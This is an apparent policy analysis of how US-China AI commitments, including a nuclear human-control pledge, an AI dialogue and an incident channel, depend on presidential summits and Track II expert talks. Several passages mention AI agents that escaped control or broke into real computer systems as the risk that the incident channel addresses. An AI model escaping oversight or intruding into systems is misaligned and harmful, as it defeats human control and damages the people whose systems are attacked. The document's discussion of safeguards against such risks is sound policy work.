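| AI dialogue, Beijing, May 2026 | Not public | Scott Bessent, then China's Foreign Ministry | Only China | 2 | First session in New York in September |
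| Next session by November, Washington, September 2026 | He Lifeng, Bessent and their teams | Both governments | Yes | 2 | No session announced |
| Incident channel, Washington, September 2026 | The same teams | Both governments | Yes | 2 | No sign that it has opened |
| Humans in military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Not public | Bessent | No | 1 | No Chinese confirmation |

Officials prepared every commitment whose origins are public, but each became public around the time of a meeting between presidents. With larger groups of countries, China has let an ambassador or a vice minister endorse principles on AI. There are at least five possible reasons why China treats Washington differently. They are mostly compatible, but they lead to different expectations about what the table should contain.

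### Xi's control of foreign policy

China's commitments to Washington may come from Xi because nobody else in Beijing can make them. In March 2018 the Party upgraded its leading group on foreign affairs, which had coordinated policy for decades, into the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, chaired by Xi. At the commission's first meeting that May, he called for stronger central control of all foreign work. The legislature had just removed the two-term limit on the presidency, so a foreign leader who got a promise from Xi could expect to deal with him for many years.

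The Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, wrote this arrangement into statute. It puts foreign relations under the Party's leadership and has Xi's commission set policy, coordinate it, and supervise how others carry it out. Under separate articles, the State Council manages foreign affairs and the Central Military Commission conducts military exchanges. Beijing mostly worked this way already, but an official who departs from the Party's line on foreign policy now also risks breaking the law.

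Chinese officials call foreign policy led by Xi's personal meetings "head-of-state diplomacy" (*yuanshou waijiao*). In Busan in October 2025, Xi told Trump that the two of them were "at the helm" of relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi navigates China-US relations amid global uncertainty* (2026). After the Beijing summit, Wang Yi counted two meetings, five phone calls and several letters between the two leaders since Trump's return to office, and credited these contacts with keeping relations broadly stable. In November 2026, Xi called the guiding role of head-of-state diplomacy "irreplaceable", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, thought the remark was aimed at Washington. The official English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer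 China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include it.

Such statements are weak evidence of how Beijing makes decisions. A Chinese official takes no risk by crediting Xi, and would probably do so even if Xi had only approved a text that others wrote. Officials and state media also describe relations with other countries this way. In Global Times' *Xi welcomes Trump, meets Putin and Lee as APEC diplomacy gathers pace* (2026), Chinese experts praise head-of-state diplomacy. Xi had also met Vladimir Putin that day, and Putin counted four meetings between them that year.

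The record on AI is better evidence that these commitments come from Xi. If he decides, we would expect officials to repeat positions he has approved and refuse anything new until he approves it. The nuclear pledge fits this pattern. If Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment was right that China's leadership was less enthusiastic than its policy specialists about limits on AI in nuclear systems, American diplomats could have persuaded every specialist in Beijing and still not obtained a pledge.

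Xi can approve a joint statement without meeting the other leaders. In January 2022, the leaders of China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France did this when they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Xi's control of policy therefore explains why his consent matters, but not why his consent on AI has coincided with summits.

The pattern also predates the 2018 reforms. Obama and Xi announced the hacking agreement in 2015, and Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in 1998 that their countries would stop aiming nuclear weapons at each other. Jiang shared power with senior colleagues much more than Xi does, but the announcement still came at a summit.

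### Bargains that cross institutions

Some bargains involve both China's ministries and its armed forces, which have no common superior below Xi. Josef Gregory Mahoney, a political scientist at East China Normal University in Shanghai, argues more generally in *The Art of Strategic Engagement* (2026) that only leaders have the political capital to make major trade-offs and overrule institutions that resist them.

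Suppose Washington offered to let Chinese companies buy a better chip if the Chinese army required an officer to confirm every target that an AI system selects. The companies would benefit, but the rule would slow the army somewhat. He Lifeng could estimate what the chips were worth, but he could not accept the rule on the army's behalf. The generals could reject the offer without considering the companies. Only Xi could order the army to give something up for the benefit of Chinese industry.

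American presidents have a similar role. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the chip restrictions that Washington issued three days before Shenzhen, and that the heads of both departments sat beside Trump while he called Xi a friend. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing attributes the new restrictions to divisions within the administration. This gives Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with Trump himself, whom she called "Xi's best option".

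As far as anyone outside the two governments knows, none of the AI commitments in the table involved a trade between fields. Some should have if summits mattered because only leaders can make such trades. China received no chips for the Lima pledge, and the United States only repeated a promise it had already made. The two countries have traded between fields on other subjects, as when they exchanged chemical controls for a tariff cut at Busan. But that exchange did not involve the army, and He and Bessent had done much of the negotiating for the deal that included it.

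The argument is stronger for military subjects, even when nothing is exchanged. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi, Trump and Putin issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It repeats the 2022 sentence about nuclear war and adds that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Chinese officials had long been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington, and a vice premier for trade could not have promised such a dialogue. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue. It also does not mention AI, so the three leaders missed an easy opportunity to put human control in writing.

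### Holding back for the summit

Beijing may also slow lower-level talks on purpose. If Trump can get commitments from Xi that Bessent cannot get from He Lifeng, he has a reason to keep meeting Xi, and perhaps to restrain his own agencies before each meeting. Yang's view that the word "irreplaceable" was a message to Washington fits this motive.

If a government saves concessions for summits, we would expect it to refuse something at a lower level and then accept the same thing at a summit when nothing else has changed. The closest example on AI is human control of nuclear weapons, which China declined to endorse in Seoul and accepted in Lima, but the Seoul clause was broader. The controls on fentanyl precursors that China added around the summits of May and September 2026 are somewhat stronger evidence, because its ministries could have issued them in any month.

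China accepted stronger language on AI risk in the Bletchley Declaration than it published after the Woodside summit two weeks later. This is evidence against the idea that China was saving its concessions for the American president.

Washington also withholds things to keep its leverage. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics explains in Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds* that in September Washington wanted to extend the trade truce by only two months. Beijing would have preferred a longer extension. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called such extensions "compliance periods". The short truce lets Washington watch whether China delivers rare earth magnets, and it makes the truce an urgent subject for the presidents' next meeting in Miami.

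If Beijing hoped that summits would bring restraint, it got little in November, when the chip rules came out while Trump was preparing to travel. Outsiders also can't easily tell a tactical delay from a real wait for Xi's approval, because both look like months of silence followed by agreement. Evidence that Wang or He already had permission to agree and still waited would show that the delay was tactical, but Beijing does not publish its negotiators' instructions.

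### The summit as a deadline

An American president wants something to announce after a summit, so his staff ask every agency for results. Chinese ministries have to clear any wording with their superiors in time for the meeting. Officials who might otherwise argue over an item for another year have to settle it or drop it.

The timing of the 2026 meetings fits this well. The Beijing summit ended on 15 May and led to two new bodies, the AI dialogue and a Board of Trade that deals with tariffs. The AI dialogue first met on 20 September, four days before the White House talks. The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, six days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to Ng.

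Of the 188 days from the end of the Beijing summit to the Shenzhen meeting, only 14 fell in the week before a summit. If officials had chosen the two meeting dates at random, the chance of both falling within those 14 days would have been about one in 180. Two meetings are a small sample, and other working groups may have met at quieter times, but the timing was almost certainly not a coincidence. It would also fit if Beijing had been holding back. Unlike a decision by Beijing to hold back, however, a deadline should hurry the Americans as well, and it apparently did, since Bessent's team was still negotiating the day before Xi reached the White House.

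Deadlines may also help explain the modest results. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might want to start with something easy in order to show results. Negotiators would need much longer to agree on a list of incidents that each country must report than to agree to hold another meeting.

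A summit date does not guarantee a result, though. Bessent described an AI agenda for Shenzhen nine days beforehand, and the meeting still produced no joint text on AI. In 2024 officials held the Geneva talks with no summit approaching. The AI session due in November 2026 had a published deadline, but no presidents would attend it. If it was delayed, that would suggest a written deadline is a weak substitute for a president's visit.

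This explanation gives the American president about as much importance as Xi. Bessent said in November that the AI dialogue existed at Trump's direction, Sputnik reported. Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan University's Institute of International Studies, also thinks the American attitude matters a great deal. He told the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin (2026) that Biden's government agreed on some guiding principles with China but kept treating it mainly as a rival. He thinks the Beijing summit moved relations from a "tactical" pause to a search for substantive agreement on important questions. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) similarly credits the summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

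Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, is less hopeful. He called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's three meetings but told NDTV that it would not change Washington's decision to compete with China. On AI, the table gives little support to Wu's view. The most precise commitment, on nuclear weapons, came from a meeting with Biden, who never made a state visit to China as president and whose attitude Wu considers negative. Trump's meetings have produced more frequent contact and a higher-ranking Chinese negotiator, but so far no principle that both governments have stated in the same words.

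Good relations between two leaders also end when one of them leaves office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office. The Geneva channel did not continue after the president who set it up left office.

### Which agreements the public hears about

The pattern may also arise partly because summit agreements are more likely to become public. Both governments publish accounts of a summit and reporters study them closely, whereas two department directors can settle something by telephone without announcing it. Suppose, for illustration, that officials reach 20 agreements on AI in a year and publish one, while the presidents reach five and publish them all. Five of the six public agreements would then come from summits, even though officials made 20 of the 25 in total.

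News reports also credit presidents with work that officials did. The Straits Times wrote that Trump and Xi "agreed on the new AI alert system" at the White House, but officials had apparently settled it before the two men met.

Wording can become stronger in the same way. After Shenzhen, Bessent said humans should be "involved" in military decisions. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) reported this as an agreement that humans should make the final decisions, and the headline of Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) went further. A reader of only these reports would think Xi had accepted a much stricter rule than Bessent described.

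But publicity cannot explain the Lima pledge, because Washington had asked for a public declaration and Chinese diplomats could not have met that request by accepting the principle in private. Beijing also does not generally hide its officials' work. China's Commerce Ministry announced both the AI session in New York and the video meeting of the Board of Trade, neither of which involved a president.

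Xi's personal authority over the armed forces is the most convincing explanation for the nuclear pledge, and Biden's last summit set the deadline. The timing of summits explains the dialogue and the incident channel better, since neither needed a military decision. He Lifeng and Bessent were able to work out the September text between themselves once the presidents had told them to talk.

### How a phrase becomes an instruction

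When Xi and an American president agree on a phrase, it has little effect in China until a ministry is assigned to carry it out. Beijing keeps some of this process private, but most of the stages are visible in the 2026 AI dialogue.

1. Officials settle the wording. The trade teams negotiated from 20 to 23 September, and by the end they had apparently agreed on a passage about AI.
2. Xi uses the wording himself. On 24 September he told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and "exchange views on its risks and benefits", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The list that China published two days later describes the dialogue in nearly the same terms. The negotiators had finished before he spoke, so he was probably using their draft.
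3. Beijing labels the result a "consensus" (*gongshi*) of the two heads of state. The word has no legal force, but a ministry that objects to the policy afterwards is objecting to Xi. In Shenzhen he said that relations depended on concrete action to implement this consensus, Xinhua reported.
4. The Party and the State Council decide who is responsible, with Wang's Party office coordinating the ministries. Outsiders usually learn of the decision when one ministry starts to speak for the subject. After the May summit, Wang described diplomats as working under the two presidents' authority and the trade teams as acting on their consensus. In September the Commerce Ministry began reporting on the AI dialogue.
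5. The responsible ministry turns the phrase into something that officials can carry out. On 28 September the Commerce Ministry announced that the next AI session would take place before the end of November. If the promise concerns private companies or citizens, the ministry may need to issue a rule. China's drug control authorities announced the ban on fentanyl 121 days after Xi had promised it.
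6. Officials bring their results to the next summit, where the leaders can endorse them and ask for more.

The leaders' instruction can lose much of its content when officials carry it out. If the presidents ask officials to exchange views, a single afternoon's conversation fulfills the request. Daniel Kritenbrink, a former American diplomat now at The Asia Group, told Arab News that some people think Beijing has largely failed to keep the commitments it made at earlier summits. He expected American officials to describe China as doing "just barely enough" to maintain the trade truce. Chinese officials have good reason to do the minimum, because doing less than the leaders agreed is dangerous and doing more means guessing what Xi wants.

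Vague wording also leaves the hardest choices to people who may lack the authority to make them. Peter Richardson of the research firm Counterpoint told Arab News that it would be hard to define what should trigger the incident channel. The presidents did not define it, so an official at the Commerce Ministry or another agency will have to propose a definition that the security services can accept. If the security services object, the question may go back to Xi.

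Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control has not visibly gone through this process. He has used versions of it since 2023, but Beijing has not publicly assigned any ministry to carry out what he told Trump. The Central Military Commission could issue a military version without outsiders ever learning of it.

The next opportunity is an "action plan" for relations that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, according to Xinhua. Wu told Global Times that the presidents had reached consensus on a range of issues and that their working teams should now carry it out. On AI, the teams would first need to know who committed to which part of the consensus. No plan was public by early December.

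## What officials can achieve without a summit mandate

Officials do most of the work of turning a presidential phrase into something usable, and experts outside government do some of it in unofficial Track II talks. A summit mandate, meaning an instruction from both presidents, has mattered much more for some of these tasks than for others.

| Task | Without a summit mandate | What the presidents have added on AI |
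|---|---|---|
| Agree what words mean | Experts have published parallel definitions | No definitions |
| Learn what the other side fears | Experts have swapped memos and played war games | General statements about risk |
| Draft text | Experts and officials have both done it | Approval of the Lima sentence |
| Keep contacts alive | Experts kept meeting; official AI talks stopped for 28 months | New official talks in 2024 and 2026 |
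| Limit the armed forces | General principles only | One narrow pledge, in Lima |
| Trade AI restraint for chips or tariffs | No known case | No known case |
| Keep talking in a crisis | Beijing has cut official channels | Not yet tested |

### Definitions and fears

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run the best-documented Track II talks on military AI. The idea came up at a forum the Tsinghua centre hosted in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the two teams had met 11 times by January 2025, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. They published nothing for the first few years because they thought privacy would build trust.

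The teams found early that they had no shared definitions of basic terms, so each side wrote a glossary for the other to read. The work has been slow, and the American version, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), came out on 30 August 2024, almost five years after the talks began. It has grown twice since. At a session in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

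The teams deliberately kept their definitions separate, which is useful when the two sides use a term differently, as they do with "autonomous weapon." Under the American glossary, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator could override it. China's official definition excludes any weapon that a human can switch off. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch is therefore autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one.

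Other entries in the American glossary are relevant to what the presidents have already agreed. "Meaningful human control" requires an informed, conscious decision by someone with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. A leader who approves a nuclear launch in six minutes because an AI system recommends it, without seeing the sensor data, would probably fail this test while satisfying the Lima pledge. "Loss of control", a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, describes the escaped agents that the incident channel is meant to deal with. "Catastrophic risk" would be far too high a threshold for that channel, since it starts at permanent harm to a fifth of a country's people (nearly 70 million in the United States) or the loss of half its infrastructure.

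Brookings does not present any of these definitions as official. Governments can write official ones without a summit, but not quickly. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, pointed out at the Brookings event that the five nuclear powers on the Security Council published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

Experts have also been fairly good at finding out what worries the other side. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thought these were among the most useful things they did. The memos made it harder for either country to believe that the other was ignorant of the dangers and would rush ahead, a belief that would give it a reason to cut corners too.

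The teams later turned to war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios about accidents in which nobody could tell whether China or the United States was at fault. Sometimes Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, and each side's choices revealed what it feared.

This knowledge goes out of date. In January 2025, the American participants thought their Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in all areas. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that by September 2026 the heads of two leading Chinese AI companies were discussing AGI publicly. The participants also learn mainly what other experts fear. Schneider said that nobody in the talks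 could speak for either military, and that the Americans were still waiting for China to publish policies on military AI comparable to their own.

### From expert drafts to official wording

Experts can agree on a text even about matters that divide their governments. From 28 to 31 October 2025, former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing to discuss topics including semiconductors. They issued a joint document, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Trump and Xi met in Busan the same week.

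The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) do something similar for scientists. Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started them in October 2023, and the fifth session took place in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists drew up "red lines" that AI development should not cross and presented them to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which doesn't connect the meeting with any later Chinese policy.

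Six months later, in Venice, the scientists worked on how to enforce the red lines, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, called for incident reporting and contingency plans. Two years later, China and the United States agreed to set up an incident channel. The scientists may have spread the idea, but by then AI agents had broken into real computer systems, which gave both governments their own reason to want a channel.

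The best-supported claim of influence concerns Lima. In spring 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported a common understanding between the two teams that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". This is closer to what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that November than to the broader Western formula of 2022. Afterwards, Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said its members were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and traced the pledge to the glossary.

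Forrest's version is hard to believe, because the glossary has no entry on nuclear decisions and came out only 11 weeks before Lima, when Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi had been working on the pledge for months. Kahl's is more plausible, since Chinese experts could have told their government that a narrow formula was available and that accepting it would mean giving up little. But Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official, so the Americans may simply have presented Washington's existing position in the unofficial talks. No negotiator is known to have said that the wording came from the experts.

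Proof of these talks' influence may never appear, partly because secrecy makes them useful. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they give governments "total deniability". Officials can adopt or drop an idea without saying where it came from. Other groups are also discreet. The American organisers of talks on military AI in Thailand in May 2024 asked DefenseScoop (2024) to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

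China-US Focus makes the broader claim that Track II talks laid "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments. Any such foundation helped little in Geneva, where the official delegations arrived with different agendas.

### Keeping contacts alive

In the 28 months between the official AI talks in Geneva and those in New York, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich and added ten terms to the American glossary. The former US diplomat Kimmel says in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that the research organisation Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West.

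Politics still hinders these contacts. Xiao said in 2025 that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder. In September 2026 Xiao wrote that American and Chinese researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they needed to be able to talk without worrying that it would complicate their future travel. Such contacts can survive a bad period between governments, but fewer people may still be taking part by the end of it.

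Beijing also uses meetings below the summit level to pass on what the leaders have said. A week before Shenzhen, Americans from political parties, business and strategic circles met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing for the US-China Political Dialogue, according to Anews (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026) reports that Wang Yi received the Americans the next day and told them that both sides should carry out the consensus of the two heads of state, but neither it nor the Anews report mentions AI.

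### Armies and chips

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agree that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight, but their agreement doesn't require any soldier to act differently. Chinese officials have made similarly general statements on their own authority, such as an ambassador's endorsement of responsible military AI in The Hague. A rule about a particular weapon would need an order from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

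Kimmel asked 13 Americans and AI specialists how likely official talks were to make progress on 12 topics. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and they gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, where the presidents had already agreed on something, and using new AI models to find and close security flaws in open-source software. The other six, who came from Track II and AI safety work, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel drew most of the 13 from personal contacts, so the poll is weak evidence about experts in general.

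Trading AI restraint for concessions on chips or tariffs is harder still, and the presidents have made no more progress on it than their officials. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent could probably draft such a deal, but only the presidents could approve it. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls a "grand bargain" on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

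Officials may not need a summit mandate to discuss AI risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a dialogue without bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities and contains them, then adopt, for its own reasons, whatever it found useful. Technical staff could do this for years without asking a president to make concessions.

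However, a country acting only in its own interest may stop well short of what would make the other one safer. Knowing about a danger is enough to make a government fix its own hospitals' software, but probably not enough to make it give up a weapon that works. It would usually want something in return, which would start the negotiation that MacCarthy and Schonander hope to avoid.

### Taiwan and the channels Beijing cut

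Official channels have been most fragile when the two governments quarrelled about Taiwan. The drug cooperation that Beijing suspended on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island, was one of eight channels it cut that day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists them:

- talks between theatre commanders
- the annual defence policy talks
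- meetings on military safety at sea
- cooperation on returning illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal cases
- cooperation against transnational crime
- counternarcotics cooperation
- climate talks

The ministry said it acted because Pelosi had gone to Taiwan despite China's strong opposition. A Defence Ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning" and "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate", China Daily reported. None of the eight channels had caused the dispute, but they were in fields that mattered to Biden's government, according to Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because the more Washington wants an incident channel, the more Beijing can gain by threatening to close it.

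Beijing again suspended talks in July 2024, this time on nuclear arms control. The two countries had met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first formal talks on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would put off another round. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan for spoiling the "political atmosphere", and said that the United States had to respect China's core interests before talks could continue (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024)).

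Washington had approved four arms packages for Taiwan since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. They included drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). When China tied nuclear talks to arms sales to Taiwan, the US State Department replied that linking the two undermined strategic stability.

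The arms sales may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, cites Lin's full answer and the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. An American official had also complained that China never gave a substantive response to US proposals. If Beijing already found the talks unwelcome, the arms sales to Taiwan gave it a respectable reason to suspend them.

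In Lima, four months after Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks, Xi endorsed human control of nuclear decisions. The United States was still selling arms to Taiwan, so it had not met Beijing's condition for nuclear talks, but Sullivan and Wang had kept negotiating. They were also officials, but each dealt directly with his president, which seems to have protected their talks better than those in the regular arms control channel.

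Even a president's backing does not guarantee that a channel will last. The cybersecurity dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in 2017 met only once. Leaders have been better at restoring channels than at protecting them. When Xi met Biden at Woodside, Beijing agreed to restore the defence policy talks, the meetings on safety at sea and the counternarcotics work it had cut 15 months earlier.

### Whether summits only ratify

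Sullivan and Wang prepared the Lima sentence, and the trade teams had apparently settled the September 2026 text before Trump and Xi met. This could suggest that the presidents themselves contribute little. MacCarthy and Schonander go further, arguing that each government already intended to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it in Lima. Their account somewhat understates the diplomacy, given China's refusal in Seoul two months earlier, but they are right that the idea predated the presidents' meeting.

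However, preparation alone has tended not to lead to official talks. When Trump took office in January 2025, experts had a glossary, years of war games and a list of shared worries, but no official AI talks are known to have followed until he and Xi agreed to a dialogue. Xiao, who has worked on the problem since 2019, thinks the main obstacles are "less technical than political".

The comparison does not isolate the effect of a summit mandate. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model might have led officials to talk even without an instruction. Trump's government had also shown little interest in AI talks before then, so American rather than Chinese reluctance could have held back earlier talks.

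A mandate can also fail for lack of preparation. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and used to work on China in the US government, called the 2024 Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". Biden and Xi had ordered it, but the delegations arrived expecting different things. In 2025, by contrast, the experts had plenty of material but no official meeting to take it to.

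The date of the next summit may matter as much as the leaders' instruction to discuss AI. Hass told Brookings that Trump and Xi announced the dialogue in May knowing they would see each other in September, and so created an expectation of some progress in between. Without a second date, officials can delay the talks and still comply with the instruction.

### The dangers of relying on two leaders

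Presidents have little time to discuss what words mean, and experts took almost five years to publish their first glossary. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, and Bessent came away with three versions of one rule on military AI. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for AI to be "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology against foreigners. An American president could agree to that phrase without knowing which meaning he had accepted.

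The arrangement also depends on the health, moods and careers of Trump and Xi. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A friendship between leaders can keep a dialogue going during a dispute over chips, but if they fall out, the dialogue starts to look like a favour that one of them can withdraw.

The Lima pledge assigned nobody to do the follow-up work, and the incident channel still has no publicly named operator. The investor Stephen Wu asked "who sits at each end?" in written comments quoted by The Straits Times.

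After the May summit, Washington asked the public to comment on how the new Board of Trade should develop. Kimmel suggests asking for comments on AI too, since most people who understand advanced models work in companies, universities and safety organisations. He also warns that both governments may be content with talks that achieve nothing, because an AI dialogue adds to a short list of summit results and makes them look responsible.

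### Proposals for a standing mandate

Several people who have worked on these talks want the presidents to give officials a permanent mandate instead of a new task at each summit. Their proposals differ mainly in how much they ask for.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular contact between technical experts in the two governments' agencies. The experts would also contact each other between meetings when something urgent happened. Senior officials would attend to give the delegations some authority, but would bring people who understand the models. Chip controls would be left to another forum. In time, the arrangement might grow into a network of regulators from many countries.

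Xiao suggests a joint technical working group on subjects such as pre-release testing, incident reporting and risk classification. For emergencies, she would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies and develop a fuller crisis mechanism later. She also wants governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting, which would restrain the United States more than China.

Kimmel would begin with a working group on one or two subjects, preferably the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its members would first share low-risk information, then cooperate more closely if that went well. He thinks a public signal from the leaders gives officials "top-cover", or protection from colleagues who might accuse them of being soft on the other side. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, quoted by AI Safety in China, would extend the Lima nuclear pledge to other nuclear powers.

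All of these proposals still need a mandate from leaders, but the presidents could issue it once, by letter or telephone if necessary. The wording would matter a good deal. A single signed page could name one agency in each country, require four meetings a year, and let technical staff report an escaped AI agent within hours without asking permission. It could also require both sides to keep meeting during disputes over Taiwan or trade.

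Beijing would probably resist the last instruction most, because it would be giving up a way to punish Washington. It might also accept the instruction and ignore it when the time came. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which some Americans recommend as a model for AI talks, is a signed text from 1998, and its meetings were among the eight channels that China cut in August 2022. When the meetings resumed, officers did not have to argue again about their purpose or who should attend.
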